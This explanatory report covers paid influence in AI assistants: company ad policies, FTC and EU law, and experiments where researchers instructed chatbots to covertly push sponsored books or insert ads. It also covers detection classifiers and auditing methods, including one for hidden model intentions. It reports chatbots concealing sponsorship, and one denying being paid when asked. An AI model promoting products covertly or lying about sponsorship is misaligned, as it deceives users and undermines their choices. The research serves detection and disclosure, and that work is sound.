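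The promise is also limited to advertising. OpenAI has other commercial relationships, such as those with publishers and software companies, and sells its own products. Any of these interests could influence answers without breaking the promise. In December 2025, shortly before the announcement, OpenAI faced criticism for app suggestions in ChatGPT that looked like advertisements, and it denied that it was testing advertisements. Users cannot check whether anyone paid for such a suggestion.

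### Policies at other companies

Qiu and Mei compared what the main companies said officially about advertising in their assistants as of May 2026.

| Service | Stated position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Advertisements can appear above or below the summary and, in some markets, within it |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements appear below the answer, after a short text that explains their connection to the conversation |
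| Perplexity | Shows products that users can buy, but advertisers cannot pay to appear among them |
| Meta AI | Helps users find products, and Meta may use their conversations to personalise advertisements on its other services; Meta's official pages do not disclose paid placement in chats |
| Claude | No sponsored links beside conversations, no influence from advertisers on answers and no unsolicited product placements |

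Google's position on advertisements in its Gemini app was less settled. In January the company said it had no current plans for them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Markey's letter to Anthropic cites a report, which Google denied, that the company had told advertisers to expect them in 2026.

Every company that shows advertisements separates them from the answer in some way, but the distance varies. An advertisement inside a Google summary is closer to the answer than one below it. Microsoft's introductory text is a subtler case, because the assistant itself appears to explain why the advertisement is relevant. Qiu and Mei knew of no public documentation of a live system that auctions places within the generated text.

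Anthropic's pledge is the broadest, and users can check part of it by looking for sponsored links. The part about advertisers' influence on Claude's answers is as hard to check from outside as OpenAI's promise, though not running advertisements removes one obvious motive for Anthropic to break it.

### Three recommendations and the law

A mattress brand might benefit from ChatGPT in three ways. It could buy a labelled advertisement below the answer. It could pay for an unlabelled sentence of praise inside the answer, which OpenAI says it does not allow. Or it could pay OpenAI nothing and still receive a favourable answer because ChatGPT relied on the brand's own publicity.

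The last possibility does not require a trick, because OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* (2026) allow sellers to send product content directly to OpenAI for use in its services. Doing so is an information subsidy. Accurate prices and measurements may well help shoppers, but sellers' descriptions of their products deserve more caution.

**United States.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 5 covers most businesses in any medium, including companies that run chatbots, unlike section 317 of the Communications Act, which applies to broadcasters. The FTC's 2015 policy on deceptively formatted advertisements treats an advertisement as deceptive if its format misleads reasonable consumers about its commercial nature in a way that matters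 to their decisions.

The labelled advertisement meets this standard if users notice and understand the label, although the advertisement's claims must also be true. The paid sentence almost certainly does not, because users would mistake it for ChatGPT's own assessment. The FTC could pursue the brand, and also OpenAI if it had helped create or present the sentence.

The FTC's EndorsementGuides also call for disclosure when an endorser has a connection to the seller that people would not expect and that would affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The Guides describe an endorser as someone who is, or appears to be, an individual, group or institution. It is debatable whether a chatbot fits that description, but the FTC would not need to settle the point because it could rely on the misleading format instead.

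If the brand paid OpenAI nothing and had no other connection to it, OpenAI has no relationship to disclose. The brand is still responsible for its own publicity and may not make false claims. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 also forbids a business from presenting a review site it controls as independent, so the FTC could act over a fake review site that ChatGPT had retrieved. If the material was truthful and openly the brand's own, the brand has probably done nothing wrong, even if ChatGPT omitted the source.

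Markey's letters cite FTC warnings about chatbots and "blurred" advertising. The agency has since deleted those warnings from its website, which may indicate a change in priorities but does not change section 5 of the FTC Act.

**European Union.** The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to businesses that deal with consumers, and its annex lists practices that are always unfair. Point 11 bans editorial content in the media that promotes a product in return for a trader's payment without making this clear. Point 11a, added in 2019, bans search results that do not clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking.

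Neither point mentions AI assistants. Point 11a fits well when a user asks for the best mattresses and the assistant searches the web and returns a ranked list in which a brand has paid for the top place. It is less clear that a court would treat a paid sentence in an ordinary chat as "editorial content in the media". A regulator could also rely on article 7 of the directive, which treats hiding the commercial intent of a practice as a misleading omission if doing so is likely to affect consumers' decisions.

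The EU's highest court has interpreted payment broadly. In a 2021 case about the clothing retailer Peek & Cloppenburg, it held that point 11 can apply when a company gives a magazine free use of protected photographs instead of money, provided there is a definite link between the gift and the promotion. This resembles the FCC's finding that a publicity film was valuable to Comcast. Under the ruling, a regulator could argue that product content supplied free to an assistant counts as payment, but it would have to show that the company running the assistant had promoted the product in return. There would be no such link if the assistant had found the content on a public web page.

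Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires that users be able to recognise each advertisement as one, see on whose behalf it appears and see who paid for it if that was someone else. Users must also have easy access to the main criteria that decided who would see it. Naming the payer separately from the advertiser would have been useful in the case of TCS Daily, the website that a lobbying firm published, but it would not necessarily have exposed the firm's clients.

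ChatGPT's labels and its explanation of why a user sees an advertisement cover much of what Article 26 requires. But Article 26 applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant does not easily fit this definition. Search engines are a separate category. The largest must keep a public archive of their advertisements under Article 39, but being a large search engine does not by itself bring a service under Article 26. The directive's general rules are therefore a firmer basis for action over an assistant's advertisements.

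The Act also defines an advertisement as something a platform presents in return for payment to promote it, so the unpaid answer would fall outside the rule even on a service that Article 26 clearly covers.

| Rule | Services covered | Labelled advertisement | Unlabelled paid sentence | Unpaid answer based on publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Most businesses, in any medium | Allowed if the label is clear and the claims are true | Very probably deceptive | The brand answers for its own claims |
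| EU directive on unfair practices | Businesses dealing with consumers; points 11 and 11a concern media content and search results | Allowed if the label is clear and the claims are true | Probably banned | Usually allowed, unless free material counts as payment |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms, except small companies | Must also identify the payer and the main targeting criteria | Banned on services it covers | Outside the rule |

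A label saying that AI produced some content does not tell the user whether someone paid for it, so a sponsored label is still needed. A mattress review marked "made by AI" could come from an independent tester or from the manufacturer. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and on marking synthetic material. OpenAI's terms also separate the two disclosures, making advertisers responsible for any notice about synthetic content that the law requires.

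### Applying the five questions

The framework's first question is easy to answer for an advertisement in ChatGPT, because the named advertiser supplied it and paid OpenAI, sometimes through an agency. OpenAI requires advertisers to give accurate information about their ownership and affiliations, but users see only the advertiser's name. A front group such as the one Philip Morris funded could still mislead users if it got past OpenAI's review.

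An advertiser in ChatGPT is buying space, which need not lower anyone's cost of gathering information. The money helps pay for a free service, which benefits users in a different way from Gandy's subsidy. The advertisement may also save the user a search. A merchant's product feed fits the theory better because it reduces the cost of gathering facts about products.

OpenAI discloses the funding on the advertisement itself, on the same screen as the answer. This is a great improvement on video news releases, whose labels reached newsrooms but were lost before broadcast. Experiments would have to show whether users read the disclosure.

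Anyone can identify a labelled advertisement in ChatGPT, and the information-subsidy framework adds little to what the label already provides. The label does not show whether a payment also changed the answer, and it is accurate in either case. OpenAI holds the contracts, training records and controls that could settle the question, so users have to rely on its word that the answer is independent.

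## Experiments with promotion written into answers

OpenAI keeps its labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers and says that advertisers cannot change the answers. Researchers have tested what could happen without that separation by building chatbots that promote products in their replies. The results show how people respond to such promotion, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT or any other assistant on the market does it.

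### How readers missed labelled advertisements in the news

News websites mixed paid and unpaid writing before chatbots could. In *Going native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) tested in two experiments whether readers recognise native advertising. In the first, participants saw a news story and an advertisement written as an article that quoted an executive of a fictitious company. The advertisement had 12 versions, whose labels differed in wording and position. Only 17 of 242 participants (7%) identified it as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

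Readers were seven times more likely to recognise the advertisement when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used terms such as "brand voice" or "presented by".

In the second experiment, the researchers tracked participants' eye movements. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of participants looked at it, compared with 90% when it was in the middle and 60% at the bottom. Only 17% recognised the articles as advertising, so many people must have looked at a label and still not realised this. The wording may be one reason, as Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) note that many people who notice the word "sponsored" do not understand that it means paid advertising.

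Wojdynski and Evans also found that people who recognised the advertisement generally judged it more harshly, so advertisers have a reason to prefer a label that few readers understand. In *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, Amazeen and Muddiman found similar problems with disclosure, but they increased recognition by preparing people in advance to spot a persuasive technique, a method called inoculation.

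### An online bookshop with secret favourites

A publisher can label a native advertisement because it is a separate article, but a chatbot can spread promotion through a whole reply and adapt it to what the user has just said. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well this works. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Participants expected to receive the book they chose.

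The system picked a fifth of the books at random to treat as sponsored, so on average they were no better than the others and no closer to what participants wanted. Without any promotion, people should have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five models: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it found the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. The five conditions were:

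- **Search placement:** the search page put sponsored books at the top of the results, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasion:** the system prompt told the model to push the sponsored book strongly and never to reveal that it was sponsored.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the model pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
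- **Concealed persuasion:** the system prompt told the model to push the sponsored book without arousing suspicion, partly by keeping all the descriptions about the same length.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's detection score was the percentage of those picks that were sponsored, so someone who picked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

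| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the 4.4-point gap between the two placement groups could easily be due to chance. The share more than doubled when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. They found no significant differences between the five models.

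Most of the low detection scores came from people who noticed nothing. Those in the persuasion group who did notice bias usually located it correctly, and on average 80.1% of the books they picked out were sponsored. Under concealed persuasion the figure was 68%, and far fewer people became suspicious. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still led many more people to sponsored books than placement alone did, so a company that feared discovery might accept the weaker persuasion.

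Salvi and colleagues also examined how the models persuaded people. In the persuasion group, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than descriptions of the others. The models praised the sponsored books lavishly and linked them to the participant's tastes, but seldom made claims that the catalogue showed to be false. They also warned participants about the other books or described them flatly. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had treated the other books this way. Because the models decided when to use each technique, this does not prove that this treatment caused the choices.

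If the chatbot also promoted the sponsored book by warning readers about the other four, a "Sponsored" label would miss part of the promotion. The label marks the praised book, while the descriptions of the others look like impartial advice. A reader who discounts the praise may still believe the warnings.

### What the label changed

The group that received the warning and labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than the group that did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The researchers planned the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect that a regulator would still consider worthwhile.

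The experiment gives much stronger evidence that the persuasion worked despite the warning and labels. People who received them chose sponsored books 28.6 percentage points more often than people in the chat-placement group, and the lower bound of the confidence interval is 19.5 points.

Two features of the design make the label's own effect harder to isolate. The researchers tested unlabelled persuasion in January 2026 and labelled persuasion in February, in separate studies, so the two groups may have differed slightly. They also tested the warning and the label only together.

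The labelled group's average detection score was only 35.1%, even though the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. People may also not regard openly announced promotion as bias. The survey question was about bias, not labels, so a participant could see that a book was sponsored, consider the recommendation fair and truthfully answer that there had been no bias. Participants were not asked whether they had seen the labels, so the survey cannot show which explanation is correct.

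A person could also reasonably read the label and take the sponsored book anyway, because the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades and the sponsored book was always among the five closest matches. Under the disclosure norm, readers should be able to weigh a funder's interest, but they need not reject everything that has a funder. By that standard, the 55.5% are a concern only to the extent that people missed the label or failed to see that it also applied to the chatbot's arguments.

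Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may work better than labelling a product. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. In that experiment, 79.1% of participants who received this disclosure remembered it. More participants (97.8%) remembered a label that only identified the chatbot as AI, but that label gave them little new information, since 98% of those who saw no label also knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

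This result may be consistent with the bookshop experiment, whose confidence interval includes a substantial reduction. The difference in wording cannot fully explain the two results, because the bookshop's customers also received a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products.

### The book or a dollar

The researchers also tested how much participants valued the books they had chosen by letting each person keep the book or take $1 in cash instead. They then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and let people choose again.

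| Condition | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept the book afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Before the explanation, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because people the chatbot had persuaded kept their books at least as often as anyone else. That conclusion seems too strong, since more than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost several times as much. The similar rates may only show that few people in any group cared much about their book.

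The explanation changed some minds in all four chat groups but had no clear effect in the search group. In the persuasion group, 26 of the about 152 people who had first kept the book switched to cash, while five people switched the other way. The drop in the number keeping the book was almost as large in the labelled group, whose participants had been warned at the start. The researchers think that the full explanation, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, gave people more information than the labels had. Some participants may also have felt that they were now supposed to object.

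Participants had little at stake in choosing a book, since they spent none of their own money and at worst would get a book they didn't enjoy. Someone spending $1,000 on a mattress would probably compare more products and read reviews elsewhere. The researchers had also asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed the easiest way to check the chatbot's advice.

Promotion could also be more effective in real shopping because an advertiser would pay to reach people who were already likely to want its product, whereas the experiment assigned sponsorship at random. The experiment's sessions were short, with a median of about 11 minutes. Over months of use, good advice might lead a user to trust an assistant more, or repeated promotion might make the user suspicious.

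### Advertisements in everyday tasks

People may expect promotion when they are choosing a product, but they have less reason to expect it when they ask for a bedtime story or a cover letter. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, tested promotion in non-shopping tasks like these.

The researchers built a chatbot that looked much like ChatGPT and ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. It identified the subject of the conversation and built a profile of the user from earlier messages. It then randomly picked one of ten related products, as a stand-in for an advertising auction, and tried to work the product subtly into its reply. The 179 participants believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. They completed three set tasks and one of their own, then used the chatbot freely for a few minutes.

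Participants used a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a disclosure. Each version ran on both models, which made six groups of 28 to 31 people.

The chatbot advertised products an average of 7.87 times per conversation. Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant noticed the course providers Coursera and LinkedIn "but never felt it was sponsored", and assumed that the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. This was a sensible guess, since models have probably learned a lot about popular brands from their training data, as Tang and Shin (2026) point out in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*. Other participants mistook links to the advertised products for references, which made the answers seem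 better supported.

Participants rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and more helpful than the one without advertisements. But when Tang and colleagues had a language model grade answers to a standard set of conversational tasks, the advertising version scored lower in every category. High ratings from users are therefore poor evidence that an assistant's answers are free of advertising. The groups were small, however, and the results differed between models. GPT-3.5 inserted products more clumsily, and participants who received its unlabelled advertisements had the most negative view of the products.

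### What the "Sponsored" link achieved

The disclosure was a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply that contained an advertisement. Clicking it opened a window that named the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them. Tang and colleagues reported that only 51.7% of the participants who received the link noticed it. In their accounts of the study, between two and four people clicked it.

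The link still seems to have affected opinions. Participants who used the labelled GPT-4o chatbot rated it lower on every quality in the questionnaire than those who used the unlabelled one, and people who received the disclosure were generally more sceptical. Labels had less effect on chatbot ratings in the bookshop. The overall experience was rated 4.03 out of 5 on average with labels and 4.16 without, a difference that was not significant after correction.

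The two experiments measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Tang and colleagues asked people what they thought of the chatbot and the products but did not have them choose between products. A person may trust a chatbot less and still follow its advice, especially when the advice seems harmless. The labels also differed. The bookshop labels appeared beside particular books, while the blue link applied to a whole reply, and users had to click it to see which sentences were advertising.

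Far more people, about 18, asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop, with requests such as "remove the portion about nike, please." GPT-4o tended to put these requests ahead of further advertising, while GPT-3.5 struggled to comply. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise and complained afterwards that it had said no. A user therefore cannot rely on an assistant's own answer about whether it is advertising.

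Another participant, who was applying for a teaching job, received a cover letter that praised the design service Canva. If the applicant had sent the letter, the employer would have read the advertisement without the "Sponsored" link, which was part of the chat page. Television stations removed the labels from video news releases before viewers could see them. Here, a user could remove the label by accident when copying the text.

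### When a disclosure reaches the reader

These chatbots fit the definition of native advertising better than that of an information subsidy. The researchers acted as both source and carrier, and no outside company supplied ready-made material. Participants may have saved some searching, but a chatbot without hidden promotion would have saved them just as much. The framework is therefore useful here almost entirely for its questions about disclosure.

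One of those questions is whether the disclosure reached the reader. An advertisement in ChatGPT is separate from the answer and names the advertiser, so the presence of a label is good evidence that it did. The label is much weaker evidence when the promotion is part of the prose, because the reader has to notice it, understand that it means someone paid, and realise that it may apply to the advice as well as the product. In the eye-tracking experiment, about half of those who received the blue link did not notice it, and many people who did notice a disclosure failed at a later step.

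A developer could test where its own users fail to recognise commercial influence. *Position* (2026), a paper on generative engine optimisation, proposes labels on answers that rely on commercially connected sources. It warns that too many labels can backfire, and recommends experiments that vary their wording and placement. The experiments would measure whether users understand the commercial connection, how much they trust the answer and whether they look for alternatives. The last measure is especially useful because a label could lead users to compare alternatives and make a better-informed choice, even if they choose the same thing.

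Users' suspicions are a poor substitute for a label. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% of participants said they had noticed bias, compared with 11.7% on the search page and 10.7% in the chat-placement group, differences too small to distinguish from chance. A regulator counting complaints about bias would have had little chance of identifying which chatbot was secretly persuading people. The researchers could identify it through a counterfactual comparison of people's choices. An outsider who cannot make that comparison would have to look for signs of persuasion in the answers, perhaps with software.

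## Detecting paid influence from the answers themselves

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as answers with and without an advertisement. If one worked reliably on chatbots' answers, a regulator could find paid promotion without knowing who had supplied the material. Campaigners traced video news releases by comparing broadcasts with the original films, but when a chatbot writes an advertisement for one user, there is no original to compare it with.

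### Training software to recognise advertisements

A classifier learns from examples that someone has already labelled correctly. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, made their own examples in an early study of the problem. They built and tested their classifiers in six steps:

1. They chose ten commercial subjects, such as banking, cars and holidays, and gathered 4,868 search terms for which advertisers compete.
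2. They entered the terms into two AI search services, YouChat and Microsoft Copilot, and kept 11,303 answers.
3. They had GPT-4 work a product and its selling points into copies of these answers, and kept 6,041 copies in which it had changed only one sentence.
4. They set aside 15% of the collection for testing. No advertised product appeared in both the training and test answers, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising brand names.
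5. They trained two small language models, MiniLM and MPNet, on pairs of neighbouring sentences, some of which included an inserted advertisement.
6. They ran the trained models on the test answers and compared the results with the correct labels.

Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an advertisement, and recall is the share of advertisements that the classifier finds. MPNet reached 98% precision and 97% recall. GPT-4, which received instructions but no training for the task, reached only 48% precision and 77% recall. When Schmidt and colleagues tested MPNet on a subject they had left out of its training, it still found nearly all the advertisements, but its precision fell to 88% for healthcare and 84% for holidays.

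MPNet and MiniLM benefited from repetitive wording in the ads GPT-4 wrote. When a product had no natural connection to an answer, GPT-4 often introduced it with a stock phrase such as "for those who", which it used 399 times. An advertiser could easily avoid such phrases, so high scores on these examples do not show that a classifier would detect ads written to evade it.

### Advertisements in unfamiliar styles

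In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested how well classifiers detect advertisements when advertisers change their style. They trained seven classifiers on 30,731 ordinary answers and 13,996 answers containing advertisements, drawn from four AI search services. Several language models wrote the advertisements, using products and claims from real sponsored search results.

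The researchers then had language models rewrite the 1,904 advertisements in the test set in four new styles. An overt advertisement praises the product openly, while a covert one may mention it as one option among several. Either kind can appeal to reason, for example by citing price or battery life, or to emotion, for example by evoking nostalgia or fear. The product, its claims and the surrounding answer stayed the same. The researchers also varied the models that wrote the advertisements, and produced nine new test sets in total.

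The table shows the percentage of advertisements that each classifier found in the original test set and in two of the new ones. Some classifiers examined one or two sentences at a time, and others examined each word or part of a word in the context of the whole answer.

| Classifier | What it examines | Familiar style | Overt emotional, newer models | Covert rational, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
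| ModernBERT | Words in context | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| BERT | Words in context | 98.3% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT | Sentence pairs | 97.7% | 99.2% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM | Sentence pairs | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| MPNet | Sentence pairs | 92.6% | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | Single sentences | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |
| Support vector machine | Single sentences | 81.2% | 72.4% | 50.8% |

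The best classifier was almost as accurate on advertisements by newer models as on those in the familiar style. Its worst result was on covert emotional advertisements by newer models, where it missed 22 of 1,904, compared with three in the familiar style. The random forest and support vector machine, which are simple enough to run on a phone, missed about half or more of the covert rational advertisements. Emotional advertisements were usually easier to detect than rational ones, perhaps because an emotional story takes extra words.

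The researchers inserted all of these advertisements into finished answers, a weakness that a real advertiser might avoid. Heineking and colleagues describe some auction designs in which advertisers would bid to change the model's probabilities for each successive word. The whole answer could then favour a sponsor without containing an inserted passage. Heineking and colleagues have not yet tested their classifiers on such answers, and they knew of no public collection of real advertisements written by language models.

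### Promotional wording without payment

Some of the false alarms in the 2024 study came from answers that sounded like advertising. One said that JetBlue Vacations "makes it easier for travelers to book". Schmidt and colleagues gave three people 50 of GPT-4's false alarms, mixed with 50 advertisements it had missed. At least two of the three also thought they saw advertising in 26 of the 50 false alarms, although the researchers had inserted none.

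Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the search services had repeated language from companies' own websites. If so, the software had detected an information subsidy. They count these detections as correct for an advertisement blocker, since a user may want to remove sales talk wherever it comes from. But a regulator enforcing a rule about payment could not use them as evidence that JetBlue had paid the search service.

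A classifier that looks for promotional wording could also miss paid influence. A mattress brand might pay to move from third to first in a list, or to have a rival left out, and the answer could still contain no promotional wording.

False alarms matter more when advertisements are rare. About 31% of the answers in Heineking and colleagues' test set contained an advertisement. Their best classifier's precision of 99.5% implies about ten false alarms among 4,316 ordinary answers, or roughly 0.2%. If only one in 1,000 real answers contained a hidden advertisement, then among 100,000 answers the classifier would find nearly all of the 100 advertisements but also raise about 220 false alarms. About two-thirds of the answers it flagged would contain no advertisement.

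### Defining influence by comparison

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence by what it changes, whatever the wording. Their formula subtracts one probability from another:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

P is probability, x is the assistant recommending or selecting a particular product, and the vertical bar means "given". The letter u stands for the user's preferences and c for the context, such as the conversation so far. The symbol π stands for an intervention, such as a paid instruction to favour the product, and ∅ for no intervention. The formula takes the probability that the assistant recommends or selects the product with the intervention and subtracts the probability that it does so without the intervention, for the same user in the same context. If u and c are left implicit, the formula shortens to P(x | do(π)) − P(x | do(∅)).

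The word "do" means that someone actually switches the intervention on or off. Comparing brands that pay with brands that don't could be misleading. Famous mattress brands may have more money for promotion and also get more recommendations because the model's training data contains more about them, so the effect of fame would look like the effect of payment. Switching payment on and off for the same brand avoids this problem.

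Qiu and Mei's definition covers paid answers, a company favouring its own products, and outsiders manipulating web pages or prompts without the company's help. All three can produce the same difference in probability, but Qiu and Mei would address paid answers through disclosure, self-favouring through competition law, and outside manipulation through security. A difference is therefore evidence of payment only if the tester knows that payment was what changed.

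The formula measures how far a payment moved the answer from the probability without intervention, not whether the answer was fair. If the model already recommends a famous brand too often because of its training data, that bias is part of the baseline.

### From product mentions to lasting preferences

Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four tiers, which generally become harder to detect.

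| Tier | What the influence changes | Invented example | How an auditor could look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product mentions | The product that the answer names | The assistant recommends a particular mattress | Search for the brand and compare how often it appears |
| Framing | The explanations or types of product that the answer emphasises | The assistant blames back pain on old mattresses and barely mentions exercise | Compare the emphasis with that of unpaid answers |
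| Redirected actions | What the user or assistant does next | The assistant sends the user to a shop that stocks mainly one brand | Find out whether the suggestion caused the later purchase |
| Long-term preferences | What the user comes to want | Over several months, the user learns to value a feature that only one brand offers | Follow users over time |

An auditor can count product mentions, but framing may not include a name to count, so the auditor has to decide what to measure and what neutral emphasis would look like. Fact-checking an answer won't reveal an alternative it omitted. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which equally accurate articles with different emphasis changed readers' attitudes to public policy.

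Framing can also promote a product indirectly. The probability of a recommendation depends on how likely each framing is and how likely the product is to appear within it. Suppose an assistant names a brand in 40% of answers that blame back pain on the mattress and in 5% of other answers. If a payment raises the share of answers that blame the mattress from 30% to 50%, the brand's overall rate rises from 15.5% to 22.5%. The rate within each kind of answer stays the same, so an auditor who compared only answers that blamed the mattress would find no effect.

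A redirected action happens after the answer, so the auditor needs to know what the user would otherwise have done. Qiu and Mei point out that an assistant that books travel may search Expedia and never consult Booking.com. Its final answer could then be an honest summary of Expedia's hotels and show no sign that a payment had excluded Booking.com. One of Qiu and Mei's few examples from a working product is Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which the company has reportedly dropped.

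Influence on long-term preferences is the hardest to study because no single conversation contains the effect. An auditor would have to separate the assistant's influence from everything else the user had read and bought, and months of monitoring would threaten the user's privacy. An assistant may also store a favourable note about a brand in its memory. The note would remain after the payment was switched off, so the original answers would not return. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence of commercial influence on long-term preferences in existing products.

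### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a company asks its assistant for a mattress recommendation 1,000 times without a paid instruction and 1,000 times with one, keeping everything else the same. The paying brand appears in 180 of the answers without the instruction (18%) and 310 of those with it (31%), so the estimated influence is 13 percentage points.

Some of that difference could be chance, because the assistant's answers vary even when nothing has changed. The standard error, a measure of this variation, is the square root of (0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 1,000) + (0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.019. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.7 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from 9.3 to 16.7 points. Because the whole interval is above zero, chance is a poor explanation for the whole difference.

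A single answer is much weaker evidence. In the test, 490 answers named the brand, and 310 of them came from the paid condition. If payment and no payment were equally likely beforehand, an answer that names the brand raises the probability of payment from 50% to 310 ÷ 490, or about 63%. If only one brand in 100 paid, the same answer would raise the probability from 1% to 1.7%.

If 31 of 100 answers from an assistant named the brand, the probability of payment would rise from 50% to more than 99%. But this calculation relies on knowing that the brand would appear in 18% of unpaid answers and 31% of paid ones. Without those rates, an outsider who sees the brand in 31 of 100 answers may be looking at a paid promotion or at a popular mattress that always appears that often.

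Detecting a smaller effect also requires more answers. About 170 answers in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 31%, but a rise from 18% to 21% would require about 2,700 in each.

### Substitutes for the unpaid version

Outsiders cannot see how an AI would answer without a paid contract, so they have to compare its answers with something else. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* compared them with older answers. The marketing agency found that brands' visibility in ChatGPT had been changing since 1 December 2025 and called this a "smoking gun". But OpenAI could have updated its model or search system at that time for reasons unrelated to advertising, and comparing dates cannot show which explanation is right. According to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, speculation about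 paid placements was already widespread before OpenAI began testing advertisements.

Another approach is to ask the same question from different accounts. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, suggest varying the apparent location, browser data and user profile so that different advertisements appear. A tester would keep what all the answers share and treat brands that appear in only some of them as possible promotion. The tester would miss a brand that had paid to reach everyone, and could also mistake useful personalisation for advertising, since a user who sleeps badly in hot weather should get different mattress advice from other users.

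*ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, published by Communicate, describes an August 2026 study of ChatGPT's labelled advertisements. Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements. An account's odds of being shown an advertisement fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of household income associated with it. The study could not explain why, and it had no version of ChatGPT without advertisers' money for comparison.

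Good design can remove some other sources of error. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has an AI model operate the test accounts and compares results for the same simulated person, so that the model's biases cancel out. But platforms may ban test accounts, and a new account may not behave like one with a long history, as *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes in an audit of TikTok. A long history could be even harder to imitate with an assistant that remembers years of conversations.

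A tester might also try to suppress the promotion. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models and found that a short request from the user removed the sponsorship effect in all of them, except where the sponsored product was harmful. A tester could therefore ask a question with and without the request and look for brands that disappear when it is added. However, the request also changes what the user is asking for, so a brand might drop out for reasons unrelated to sponsorship. The paper also found three silent implementation failures that the original paper's description had not ruled out, which is a good reason for testers to publish their exact code and answers.

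*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) describes a more promising substitute. Amram gave a model hidden instructions and collected answers that showed no obvious sign of them. A base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, then calculated how probable each answer was under two descriptions of its writer, one neutral and one in which the assistant secretly wanted, for example, to harm the user. Adding up the evidence from many answers showed which description fitted better.

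The method scored 0.94 at telling the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one when it used 30 answers at a time, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when it saw the same answers and both possible instructions. In another test, which used number sequences from models told to love owls or trains, the method scored 0.62 with one sequence and 0.96 with 30. In the clearest case, a base model from a different family worked almost as well, so an outsider might not need the company's own base model.

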